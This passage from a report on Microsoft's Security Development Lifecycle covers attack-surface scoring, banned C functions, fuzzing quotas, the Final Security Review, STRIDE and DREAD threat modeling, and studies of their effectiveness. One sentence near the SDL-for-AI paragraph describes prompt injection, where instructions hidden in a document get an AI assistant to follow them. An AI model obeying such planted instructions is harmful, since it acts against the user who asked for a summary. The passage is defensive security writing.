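| Services installed but not started, restricted | 0.4 | 0 | 1 (0.4) | 0 |
| Dynamic web pages | 0.6 | 5 (3.0) | 0 | 5 (3.0) |
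| Guest account | 1.6 | 1 (1.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Shared folder that anyone can change | 0.9 | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 12.7 | 2.6 | 8.4 |

The default score falls by about 80 percent, but with every feature turned on, the score is only a third lower than the first design's. Most of the improvement therefore depends on customers leaving features off.

Howard and colleagues warn against trusting the total. Adding sockets to accounts mixes different units, so the count for each kind of feature is more informative. The formula also does not account for how features combine, and it gives a socket the same weight whether or not the service behind it runs as an administrator. It works for comparing two versions of Windows, but not Windows with Linux. They explain few of the weights in the paper.

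Their own figures show that the score only loosely tracks the risk from a particular attack. They applied Microsoft's security checklists to two older systems running IIS. The score of Windows NT 4.0 fell from 598.3 to 395.4, or 34 percent, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1, or 11 percent. The paper reports that Code Red did not affect systems set up this way, so whether the flawed feature was on mattered more than how far the score fell.

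Microsoft's marketing was less careful. When Ballmer launched Windows Server 2003, he said it had "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than an older version of Windows NT. Coffee (2003) responded with a one-word paragraph, "What?", in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*.

### Writing and testing the code

During implementation, developers follow rules that exclude known mistakes. The C function strcpy, for example, copies text without checking that it fits. The C library is more than three decades old, and Howard (2011) points out in *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Banned Function Calls* that computers were much less connected when the library was written. Microsoft banned strcpy and many related functions. Microsoft (2012) demonstrates that when a developer adds the file banned.h to a program, the compiler flags every banned function. The replacement functions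 require the developer to state the size of the destination.

In 2009 Microsoft decided to ban memcpy, one of the most common functions in C. According to Microsoft (2009), the company bans only functions that have caused vulnerabilities and have a workable alternative. Developers can still misuse the alternatives. For example, if a booking server takes the size from a calendar file, an attacker can write a false number in the file.

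Developers also run the analysers PREfix and PREfast, which Microsoft was already using before the 2002 push. These are good at finding buffer overruns but miss other errors, so people still read the riskiest code. Reviewers who find a mistake that the tools missed can suggest a new check. By 2012 Microsoft also wanted developers to annotate their code, for instance with the intended size of a buffer, so that the analysers could check the code against the annotations.

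The compiler then adds protections against the flaws that remain. Microsoft's *Phase 3* requires the GS overflow check and data execution prevention, both of which Microsoft had used in Windows XP Service Pack 2, along with two more:

- Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads parts of a program at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who has overwritten a return address no longer knows where to send the processor.
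- SafeSEH makes Windows check that an error-handling routine is one the program registered before running it. Attackers had learned to overwrite the addresses of these routines, which let them take control before the GS check ran.

A tool called BinScope inspects the finished program to confirm that the developers used the required settings.

Microsoft's *Phase 4* sets quotas for fuzzing in the verification phase. Testers must feed the calendar-file reader at least 500,000 malformed files, including at least 250,000 after they last fixed a bug above the bar. If they fix one after 400,000 files, they have to continue to 650,000. The server's network code must also handle 100,000 malformed packets without an error.

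These quotas are large but still leave many flaws for an attacker to find. If one random file in a million triggers a flaw, 500,000 tests have a 61 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who tries ten million files should trigger it about ten times. Fuzzing does better than this estimate when testers choose good starting files, which Microsoft says can double its effectiveness.

The team also holds its own security push, usually for about three weeks around the start of public testing. It updates the threat models and reviews code, starting with code that faces the network, runs with high privileges or has had flaws before. The team uses the push to find flaws and fixes them afterwards. Lipner and Howard admit that the timing was a historical accident, because Windows Server 2003 happened to be at this stage when Microsoft ordered the 2002 push. Microsoft kept the timing because it lets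 reviewers examine the final version, including old code that nobody had changed.

### The Final Security Review

The booking server must pass the Final Security Review before it can ship. Microsoft introduced the review in late 2002 and early 2003 for Windows Server 2003, where it significantly changed the default settings. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) described the first review as a well-defined way to answer the question "Are we there yet?"

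The central security team carries out the review, starting with a questionnaire and an interview. It checks the threat models and the tool results, and looks again at bugs that the product team first recorded as security problems and then decided were harmless. It also checks whether newly reported flaws in similar products affect this one. For a major product, it adds penetration testing.

The reviewers might find that one of these "harmless" bugs, a crash caused by a strange calendar file, is really a buffer overflow. If they find several such mistakes, Lipner and Howard want the team to return to the phase that should have caught them and fix the cause, perhaps with better training or tools.

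In 2005 the review took place two to six months before the product was complete. By 2012 Microsoft advised starting it four to six weeks before release, although a review could take up to six weeks. A team that started late and had many problems would therefore miss its release date.

Microsoft's *Phase 5* describes three outcomes. The first is a clean pass. The second is a pass with exceptions, when the advisor accepts that the team can't meet a requirement and that the risk is tolerable. For example, the booking server might depend on an old component that doesn't work with ASLR. The team must then record the exception and fix the problem in the next release.

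If the advisor and the team can't agree, the advisor must withhold approval and the product can't be released. The team must then either meet the requirement or escalate. If it escalates, the advisor and the team write a joint report for the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security, who help decide. A team that wrongly claims to be outside the SDL, or ships without approval, fails immediately, and both executives are told.

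This gave the security team a power that the Secure Windows Initiative had lacked when it could only advise. The product group neither chose nor paid the reviewers, so they were also more independent than the Common Criteria evaluators whom Anderson criticised. But the reviewers still worked for Microsoft, and its executives could overrule them to meet a deadline.

Under the written standard, no release can pass with a known vulnerability of even "low" severity, whereas Microsoft's monthly updates mostly deal with "important" and "critical" ones. Yet the same document lets teams carry unresolved security issues over to the next release. How strict the review was in practice depended on how freely advisors and executives granted exceptions. Lipner and Howard do not report the number of exceptions granted or products delayed.

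### After release

The team has to prepare for flaws before it ships the software. It names three to five engineers, three to five marketing staff and one or two managers as emergency contacts, and one of them must be available at any hour. It also lists all code from outside the team by file name, version and source, so it can respond if that code turns out to be vulnerable.

A year later, a researcher sends Microsoft a calendar file with a stated count of 1,073,741,825 entries of four bytes each. The server multiplies the two numbers to decide how much memory to reserve. The result should be 4,294,967,300, but a 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so it wraps around to 4. The server reserves four bytes and then copies much more data into them. Engineers call this an integer overflow, and Lipner and Howard wrote that its importance had grown dramatically in the previous four years.

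Besides fixing the server, the engineers hold a post-mortem to ask why the team and its tools missed the mistake. If an analyser could recognise the pattern, its developers add a check, and other product groups find the same error the next time they scan their code. One general rule of this kind, in the 2012 guide, requires safe arithmetic wherever new code calculates how much memory to reserve. This feedback is probably the SDL's biggest advantage over a single push, because one report can lead to fixes in products that the finder never looked at.

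Product groups needed to know the requirements in advance to plan their work, so Microsoft issued new ones every six months and announced them three months before they took effect. A product had to meet the requirements in force when it registered for review. At release, it also had to meet every requirement more than a year old, so a slow project could not avoid new requirements for long. Microsoft could also add urgent requirements at any time.

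### Coverage, training and the central team

In 2005 the SDL covered software that handled personal or sensitive data, that organisations used, or that connected to a network. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that this was about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped. The exceptions were stand-alone programs such as the "Magic School Bus" games for young children. By 2012 the SDL covered these games too, along with anything else attractive to children of 13 or younger. Service packs also came under the SDL, but the current rules applied only to their new features, so old code could stay under older standards for years.

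Engineers working on covered software had to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard explain that even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about cryptography than about buffer overruns. A session typically took half a day, though they call the training a significant investment. One session for each of the 8,500 people in the Windows push would take about 18 work years, compared with at least 1,400 for the push itself.

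Managers received regular figures on each product group, including the share of engineers trained and the rate at which outsiders found vulnerabilities after release. Tracking that rate was a change, at least inside the company, because Mundie had said in 2002 that Microsoft would not judge its progress by vulnerability reports. Lipner and Howard accept that such figures are only proxies for security.

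The Secure Windows Initiative became the central team. It maintained the SDL, taught the courses, supplied the advisors, ran the final reviews and investigated reported flaws. Microsoft kept it small so that product groups would remain responsible for their own code.

### What the security team thought worked best

Lipner and Howard asked the central team which parts of the SDL were most effective. The team put threat modeling first, because people use it to decide where to direct their reviews and tests. Bug counts understate its value, since a good threat model prevents some flaws from being written. Lipner and Howard add that threat modeling achieves nothing if nobody acts on the results.

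The team thought penetration testing was a poor way to find and fix flaws, and the paper states that it "is not the way to achieve security". Threat modeling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing are more thorough. The right use of a penetration test is to check that earlier work. If the test turns up many flaws in the booking server, the team should repeat the work, because the testers have probably found only some of them.

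The authors acknowledge that these are the opinions of people who ran the process. Microsoft had not yet removed any part of the SDL to see what happened, so the ranking is weak evidence about how much each part contributed. The case for combining methods is stronger. Because testers have to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format, it catches errors that a general code scanner misses. Five years after the Gates memo, Howard's *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* still took a similar view, calling tools critical "to a point" and saying there is no silver bullet.

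### Versions for other teams

The original SDL suited products that took a year or more to build. Many teams were moving to agile development, in which they finish a small piece of working software in sprints of a few weeks each. They could not fit a three-week security push into each sprint, so in 2009 Microsoft published a version of the SDL that sorts the tasks by how often a team must do them.

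Microsoft's *Appendix P* lists tasks that belong in every sprint, such as compiling with GS and following the firewall rules. Microsoft's *Appendix R* covers tasks that a team does once, such as naming its security expert and producing a first threat model. Microsoft's *Appendix Q* puts the rest, including updating the bug bar, in groups called buckets. A team does one task from each bucket per sprint and must complete them all within six months. With two-week sprints, it could release a dozen versions before it got to a particular task.

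Microsoft also adapted the SDL for other companies. In 2008 it released its threat modeling tool and a model for judging how advanced a company's practices were, and it set up a network of consultants, as Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Offers SDL Tools to the Masses* (2008) reported. In 2010 it released a simplified SDL with 16 required activities. Manual code review and penetration testing were optional in this version, though Microsoft still required its own teams to have the most dangerous code reviewed.

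Cloud services changed the process more. Microsoft can update them several times a day, so a single review weeks before release no longer makes sense. Microsoft (2024) calls its new approach "continuous SDL". Tools such as CodeQL, a static analyser, examine code throughout development. A compliance engine collects their results, starts corrective work when a service falls short, and keeps the data as evidence that the service met each requirement. In 2023 Microsoft introduced six requirements, retired six and made major changes to 19. It had also begun to require a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, in response to a US executive order.

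In trials of CodeQL, teams dealt with 92 percent of the resulting tasks "in a timely fashion", and the number of trial services using the tool rose by 77 percent. Neither figure measures whether the services had fewer vulnerabilities, and Microsoft doesn't define "timely".

The final check still exists for online services. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, a central system creates a task for each requirement, and a security manager and a privacy manager both verify that the developers completed it. Reviewers can also block a change before it enters the shared code, according to Microsoft's description of current practice. Continuous SDL became part of the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme Microsoft launched in November 2023. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Secure Software Development Initiative* (2024) describes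 the initiative as the successor to Trustworthy Computing.

By 2026 Microsoft had extended the SDL to AI systems. Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve* quotes Yonatan Zunger, a Microsoft security executive, who calls for a "flexible, comprehensive" approach. The older rules don't cover some of the new risks. For instance, an attacker may hide instructions in a document that someone asks an AI assistant to summarise, and banning strcpy doesn't stop the assistant from following them.

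### Cost, paperwork and small firms

Lipner and Howard say that fewer patches and happier customers are worth more than the SDL costs, but they give no figures for either. The claim is plausible for Microsoft, because it had to test a single Internet Explorer patch on many combinations of browser and operating system. A company with one product and a few dozen customers saves much less when it avoids a patch.

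The SDL also involves a lot of paperwork. A team can fail its final review for not documenting something properly, which could encourage people to care more about the forms than the code. Tony Rice, who manages security programmes at Microsoft, says in a video on Microsoft's site that the process "isn't just about ticking boxes". Automatic evidence collection spares developers some clerical work, but it works best for things a tool can measure, such as whether a team ran a scanner. The quality of a threat model is harder to assess automatically. Microsoft accepts that it may never fully automate some controls, and it still has people review its most critical systems.

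Small firms have the most difficulty with the central team, which Lipner and Howard consider critical. A firm with ten programmers can't set aside a group to train, advise and review the others. Lipner and Howard suggest outside training and consultants, but they prefer an internal team because the team has to be available often and see sensitive information. The 2012 guide tells outsiders to use common sense and choose the parts that suit their resources.

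In *The Security Development Lifecycle*, a talk to web-security specialists, Lipner (2010) presented the simplified SDL as suitable for organisations of any size. That is fair for the technical rules, since a small firm can turn on compiler protections, avoid banned functions and run a free fuzzer at little cost. The firm will find the Final Security Review much harder to copy, because a consultant the owner hired is in a poor position to stop the owner from shipping.

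## From 1999: STRIDE and threat modeling as routine engineering

Microsoft's security team ranked threat modeling as the most effective part of the SDL, but the company's first written method for it predated the SDL by five years. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) described six kinds of threat that every product team should look for while designing its software. They published the paper in an internal journal, and Adam Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that outsiders could not read it for about a decade. Shostack, who had set tests for Microsoft with Schneier in 2002, joined the company in 2006 and later ran its threat modeling.

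Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish threats and attacks from vulnerabilities. A threat is something harmful that could happen, such as a stranger reading a password. An attack is an action taken to make it happen, such as listening in on the network.

The initials of the six threats spell STRIDE. Microsoft later paired each one with the security property it violates.

| Threat | Property it violates | What the attacker does |
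|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretends to be another person or computer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changes data or code without permission |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Reads something private |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stops others from using the system |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Does things that the attacker's account does not allow |

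STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, so the same flaw can appear under several headings. Kohnfelder and Garg mention buffer overflows under four of the six. The overlap does little harm in practice, because the list is meant to help engineers notice problems, and a fix works whichever heading led them to the problem.

### A login service, step by step

Suppose a team is designing the login service for a company's website. It starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, here the user's browser. Processes are running code, here the login server. Data stores hold data at rest, here the password store and the log. Data flows are the arrows between the other elements, and this service has five:

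1. The browser sends a username and password to the server.
2. The server asks the password store for the user's record.
3. The store returns the record.
4. The server writes the result of the attempt to the log.
5. The server sends the browser an error message or a session cookie, a token that keeps the user logged in.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, where privileges change. One boundary separates the browser from the server, because anybody on the internet can send the server a message. Another separates the server from the two stores, which are on a different machine with its own administrators.

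In the STRIDE per element version of the method, the type of element determines which threats to consider. Teams consider spoofing and repudiation for external entities, and all six threats for processes. For data flows and data stores, they consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, adding repudiation for stores that hold logs. The login service therefore has 2 + 6 + 15 + 7 = 30 combinations of element and threat to consider. Teams may treat similar elements as one, a shortcut called reduction. If this team treats the two internet flows as one and the three internal flows as another, 21 combinations remain.

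| Element | Threat | What could go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Spoofing | Someone logs in with a stolen password | Ask for a second proof, such as a code from the user's phone |
| | Repudiation | A user denies having logged in | Log the time, account and network address of each attempt |
| Server | Spoofing | A fake site copies the login page | Offer security keys, which do not work on a fake site |
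| | Tampering | An intruder replaces the server's program files | Let only the installer change them |
| | Repudiation | The server lets someone in without recording it | Write the log entry before sending the cookie |
| | Information disclosure | Error messages reveal which usernames exist | Give the same message for every failure |
| | Denial of service | A flood of attempts overloads the server | Limit attempts from each address |
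| | Elevation of privilege | A long username overflows a buffer and runs the attacker's code | Check the length; run the server under a restricted account |
| Internet flows | Tampering | Someone on the network changes a message | Use TLS, the standard web encryption, which also detects changes |
| | Information disclosure | Someone on the network reads the password | Use TLS |
| | Denial of service | An attacker floods the company's connection | Have the internet provider filter the traffic |
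| Internal flows | Tampering | An intruder in the company's network alters a record on its way to the server | Use TLS here too |
| | Information disclosure | The intruder reads the record | Use TLS |
| | Denial of service | The link to the stores fails | Refuse all logins until it works, and accept the outage |
| Password store | Tampering | An insider swaps a user's password for another | Restrict and log changes |
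| | Information disclosure | Someone copies the store | Keep only salted hashes, scrambled values that are slow to crack |
| | Denial of service | The disk fails | Keep a second copy |
| Log | Tampering | An intruder deletes the traces of a break-in | Let the server add entries but not change them |
| | Repudiation | An attacker forges entries by putting line breaks in a username, so nobody can rely on the log | Encode unusual characters |
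| | Information disclosure | A user types a password into the username box, and it ends up in the log | Record only usernames that exist |
| | Denial of service | Failed attempts fill the disk | Combine repeated failures into one entry |

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists four kinds of response to a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard protection, invent a new one (with caution), or accept the risk as company policy allows. Most responses in the table are standard protections. A redesign might replace passwords with passkeys, which keep the secret on the user's device and leave the server with only a public key that is useless to a thief. Attackers could then no longer steal passwords, singly or in bulk, or trick users into typing them on a fake site. Kohnfelder and Garg thought it reasonable to accept the risk of many denial-of-service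 threats, provided the team identified them and gave its reasons.

Finally, the team runs Shostack's checks, which include whether the diagram matches the finished code, whether the team considered every threat for every element, and whether each threat has a response. Here the team finds that a developer has added password resets by email. The diagram needs a new external entity, the email provider, and a new flow to it, which adds five combinations. One is serious, because anybody who can read the email can take over the account. The team makes the reset link expire after 15 minutes and asks for the second proof before accepting a new password.

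Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), a consultant's account of about nine months of work with customers, reports insecure designs in every engagement. This suggests that threat modeling finds real problems in designs that nobody has examined this way, though the account does not compare it with other kinds of review.

### DREAD

A team with 21 threats needs to decide which to deal with first. Microsoft added a scoring method called DREAD in 2002, according to a timeline by Shostack (2008). An engineer rates each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker would find it). The score is the average:

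risk = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

The table gives plausible ratings for two threats to the login service.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the password store | 9 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Error messages reveal usernames | 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.0 |

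DREAD ranks a minor leak above the theft of the whole password store because it averages the ratings, so an easy attack can score high despite doing little damage. The ranking also depends on the rater's assumptions. A colleague who assumes that attackers find everything would give both threats 10 for discoverability, and they would tie at 8.2.

Shostack objects that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation. He explains that people added it because they thought threat modeling "obviously" needed a way to manage risk. The method he describes in 2008 leaves it out. The SDL's bug bar handles the problem better because engineers compare a flaw with written criteria instead of choosing five numbers. DREAD remained in use elsewhere, and *AegisShield* (2025) mentions its use with STRIDE to assess contact-tracing apps.

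### From experts to ordinary engineers

In 1999 Shostack and Schneier wrote their own paper on threats, focusing on smartcards. Shostack explains in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* that their method was to think carefully about the problems. That suited two experts with plenty of time, but most of Microsoft's thousands of engineers were not security specialists.

Microsoft went through more than one new process a year while looking for a method that these engineers could use. Early versions relied on brainstorming, which even experts could not do completely or repeatably. Later versions had too many steps, with nine in Howard and Lipner's 2006 book on the SDL and 11 in some others. Shostack thought most engineers could manage a step like "describe use scenarios", but that "determine threat types" was almost certainly beyond non-experts and would start arguments among experts. He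 assumed that most people doing the work had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years.

Microsoft also told engineers to "think like an attacker". Many had no idea how and were reluctant to admit it. Shostack shows security experts how such advice feels by asking them to think like a professional chef.

The 2008 method has the same four steps as the login example: draw a diagram, list the threats, choose responses and check the result. The diagrams need only a few symbols, and a typical one has between 10 and 150 elements. STRIDE per element replaced the brainstorming. Microsoft based the method on an analysis by Howard and his colleague Shawn Hernan of flaws reported to Microsoft and in the public CVE list. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) presents the rules as a chart for teaching people to find threats from a diagram, so an engineer using it knows where to start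 and which combinations are left.

Microsoft also made threat modeling fit the way its engineers already worked. Teams recorded threats as bugs and responses as features, so they could assign and track them in their existing systems. Microsoft encouraged people to start any security discussion by asking to see the threat model, which put some peer pressure on teams to have a good one.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) reports that an early prototype tool generated a very long list of threats that the user had to prune. Its replacement, the SDL Threat Modeling Tool, listed only the kinds of threat to consider for each element.

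In 2010 Microsoft released a card game, Elevation of Privilege, with a suit for each letter of STRIDE. Each card describes a specific threat, and a player scores a point for explaining how it applies to the team's diagram. Beginners usually find it easier to judge whether a given threat applies than to think of one themselves. Shostack later turned the four steps into the four questions he used in a 2014 book: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

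An anonymous reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones. Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful. He was responsible for the method, so his favourable opinion is not strong evidence. Scandariato and colleagues note that Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE worked.

### Controlled studies

Scandariato and colleagues tried to supply those figures. Over three years, 57 master's students in teams of three to five analysed the design of an online newspaper publishing system. The 41 students in the first two years analysed a version with no security features. They had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of common threats from the 2006 book. Two experts marked their reports.

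The experts calculated precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall would have been 0.29. Teams that worked longer did not find more. The students did badly on denial of service, where they missed almost three times as many threats as they found, and on repudiation, where about half the threats they reported were wrong.

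In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls. They took nearly three times as long and did slightly worse, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

The next study, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018), tested STRIDE per element against STRIDE per interaction. In the second variant, engineers look at pairs of elements and what passes between them, such as a browser sending a password to a server. Students had a four-hour lab session to analyse a system that monitors homes for smoke and other dangers. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison in a two-hour class, with students working mostly in pairs. The table leaves out the third year of the first study.

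| Study | Students | Variant | Average time | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | 41 | Element | 25.1 person-hours, half of it writing up | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8, without the writing up |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 in total | Element | 3.5 hours per team | about 0.6 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| | | Interaction | 3.95 hours per team | about 0.6 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
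| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 in total | Element | 2.27 hours per team | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
| | | Interaction | 1.9 hours per team | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

In these columns, the variants differ statistically significantly only in recall, where STRIDE per element did better. Mbaka and Tuma found no clear difference in precision or speed, but they also could not show that the variants were equally good on those measures. The simpler variant is therefore probably at least as good for beginners.

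The hourly rates differ less than they seem to, because the first study counted each student's hours separately, while the other two counted the time a whole team took. Dividing the later rates by the usual team size, about four in one study and two in the other, gives between 0.8 and 1.8 correct threats per person-hour. At that rate, a thorough analysis of even a small system takes days.

Some of the fall in precision comes from stricter marking. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if a team put it under the wrong STRIDE letter or left out its description or assumptions, although an engineer can still fix a real threat filed under the wrong letter. Under these rules, one team had seven correct threats and 63 wrong ones.

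Studies of students can show how well people with little security experience apply a method after some training, and whether one variant is easier for them than another. They are relevant because Microsoft designed its method for engineers with only a little security expertise. The students also had more training than most Microsoft practitioners. But they did not build the systems they analysed, and they had no experienced security advisor to turn to, so we can't infer from their results how many threats a Microsoft product team would miss.

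The best evidence about professionals comes from *Finding security threats that matter*, in which Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed 15 people at two automotive organisations. Some used STRIDE and others used eSTRIDE, which begins with the system's valuable assets and follows whole scenarios instead of single elements. Both groups found the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE group found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on quality, which supports Microsoft's decision to let ordinary engineers do threat modeling. With so few people, though, individual ability could explain much of the difference between the methods.

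None of these studies measured whether finished software had fewer vulnerabilities. Scandariato and colleagues did find that the third-year students changed their security requirements after using STRIDE. Before, every team assumed that users could log in securely, even though the assignment told them to address secure login. Afterwards, they asked for protection for passwords in transit, time limits on sessions and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real site. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the design a second time.

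### Threat models drafted by language models

The students in the first study spent about half their time writing up threats and still missed most of the relevant threats in the catalogue. Language models might help with both problems, since they write quickly and can go through hundreds of element-threat combinations. The published tests do not yet show how well this works.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. The best accuracy was 72 percent. A Carleton University summary attributes some mistakes to looking at a threat from the wrong perspective and others to missing the further threats it makes possible. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the five tested. The test measured skill at labelling threats, which matters much less than skill at finding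 them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) compares general models with models trained on security and telecommunications data, but it also uses a labelling task with only six threats.

*ThreatForest*, a system of cooperating AI agents, comes closer to the real task. The agents describe threats to a system and then draft the steps an attacker might take. *ThreatForest* (2026) reports that language models also did the scoring, and that a judge from a different model family agreed with them to within one level on 97.6 percent of the graded judgements. That agreement shows that the scores are consistent, but not that the threats are real. The paper acknowledges that models may share blind spots, and it does not measure how often the agents invented threats that did not apply.

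Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, point out that most evaluations measure precision and recall. They ask what makes a description useful to its reader. An engineer must understand a threat well enough to fix it, and a fluent but vague description doesn't help much. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* recommends being both curious and cautious. For now, the sensible use of a language model is to produce a first draft for someone who knows the system and can delete what doesn't apply and add what the documents leave out, such as a password reset missing from the diagram.

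### Other methods

Attack trees start with an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it. Someone who wants to log in as somebody else, for example, could guess the password, intercept the reset email or take over the server. The trees show how small weaknesses combine, which STRIDE per element can miss, but the team has to think of the goals first. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages that run from business objectives to simulated attacks and an estimate of risk. It gives managers better reasons for spending money on a fix, but it takes more work and expertise. LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, uses data flow diagrams to look for threats to privacy. It treats non-repudiation, which STRIDE aims to protect, as a possible threat. For example, a log that proves who visited a clinic's website could harm the patients.

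### Objections

One practical objection is that threat models go out of date, because a team draws its diagram during design and then changes the code for months or years. Shostack accepted that "the model is not the code" and wanted tools that could compare the two, especially for old or acquired software that had never had a diagram. Mbaka and Tuma cite interviews with staff at agile organisations who valued STRIDE but found it laborious and hard to fit into their way of working. Updating the model whenever a change adds an element or crosses a trust boundary would catch the most important changes, but only if developers recognise them.

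The list of threats also has no natural end, because each of STRIDE's finite combinations can contain any number of specific threats. Scandariato and colleagues studied diagrams that averaged 14 elements and produced an average of 214 possible threats, and they calculated that one analyst would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram. A team can shorten the list through reduction or by starting at the trust boundaries, where Tuma and Scandariato's students were more likely to identify threats correctly, but it has to accept an incomplete model either way.

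People have objected since STRIDE was introduced that some threats fall outside its six kinds. Kohnfelder and Garg listed several that software could not fully address, including a rogue administrator, theft of the hardware, and "trust abuse", such as a vendor's product sending users' personal details home without asking. The first two can be hard to prevent by changing a program, and in the third the attacker is the company modeling the threats. Shostack did not claim that STRIDE per element was universal, since it concentrated on problems for which Microsoft issued updates, and he suggested that other organisations extend or replace the list. Researchers have done so for machine learning, as *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) argues that STRIDE does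 not easily identify the risks specific to fact-checking software. Such a system could keep its data secret, stay online and admit only authorised users, yet still mislead people by calling a false claim true.

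## Evidence from 2003 to 2019: did the lifecycle reduce vulnerabilities?

The experiments on STRIDE measured how many threats people found in a design, but customers need to know how many flaws are left in the finished product. Microsoft published its first figures on this in 2004, when Windows Server 2003 had been on sale for less than a year.

### Microsoft's before-and-after counts

Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system Microsoft built with large parts of what became the SDL, so the company compared it with Windows 2000. It also compared SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000, its email server, before and after their third service packs, which contained the results of each team's security push. Howard repeated Gates's figures for all three products in a post for Microsoft. Two more comparisons for Windows come from 2005 interviews, one published by Microsoft (2005), in which Howard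 gave a percentage, and one with eWeek, in which Lipner gave total counts.

| Products compared | Unit | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| The same | Critical or important vulnerabilities | First year | Not given | Not given | 63% |
| The same | Bulletins | Not given | 62 | 24 | 61% |
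| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 15 months each | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 21 months each | 7 | 1 | 86% |

These falls are unlikely to be due to chance. If each of SQL Server's 16 bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, three or fewer would have come after it about 1 percent of the time. For Exchange's eight bulletins, the chance of one or none coming after is 3.5 percent. These calculations treat the bulletins as independent, which probably makes the percentages too low, because one discovery often leads people to look for similar flaws nearby.

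But the choice of period made a difference. Windows Server 2003 went on sale on 24 April 2003, so its first 320 days ended on 9 March 2004. Five weeks later Microsoft released a single bulletin that fixed 14 vulnerabilities, including the LSASS flaw that Sasser exploited. This may be one reason the fall over the full first year was smaller. Lipner and Howard also changed the periods Gates had used for the other two products, to 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange, without explaining why.

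IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, probably had the best early result. Howard noted that Microsoft had issued no bulletins for it in almost a year. After two years there had been one, for a component that was off by default. A public database listed 100 vulnerabilities in IIS by May 2003. IIS was now optional on most editions, but customers who installed it often ran public websites, so attackers had plenty of reason to study it.

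Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was "premature for Microsoft to make conclusive claims" about whether the SDL improved security, citing small samples and short periods. They were less careful later in the same paper, where they wrote that experience demonstrated the SDL was passing its ultimate test, the removal and mitigation of vulnerabilities.

The next comparison was between Windows Vista, the first desktop version of Windows to go through the whole SDL, and Windows XP with Service Pack 2. In April 2008, commenting on a one-year study by his colleague Jeff Jones, Howard wrote for Microsoft that Vista was on track for about 50 percent fewer vulnerabilities, although it contained more code. He listed abuse that Jones's work had attracted, such as "How can you believe this guy? He works for Microsoft!" Howard conceded that the merits of counting vulnerabilities were debatable, but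 called it the only concrete metric available. He then attributed the whole reduction to the SDL, although the count could not show what had caused it.

### Two unknowns in every count

A count of reported vulnerabilities depends on how many flaws a product contains and on how many of them people find and report. If *N* is the number of flaws and *p* is the share that people report during the period, then

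count = N × p

Nobody outside or inside Microsoft knows either number. The table uses invented values to produce the counts that Lipner gave eWeek.

| Case | Flaws (*N*) | Share reported (*p*) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | 1,000 | 0.062 | 62 |
| Windows Server 2003 has fewer flaws | 387 | 0.062 | 24 |
| Windows Server 2003 has as many flaws, but people report fewer | 1,000 | 0.024 | 24 |
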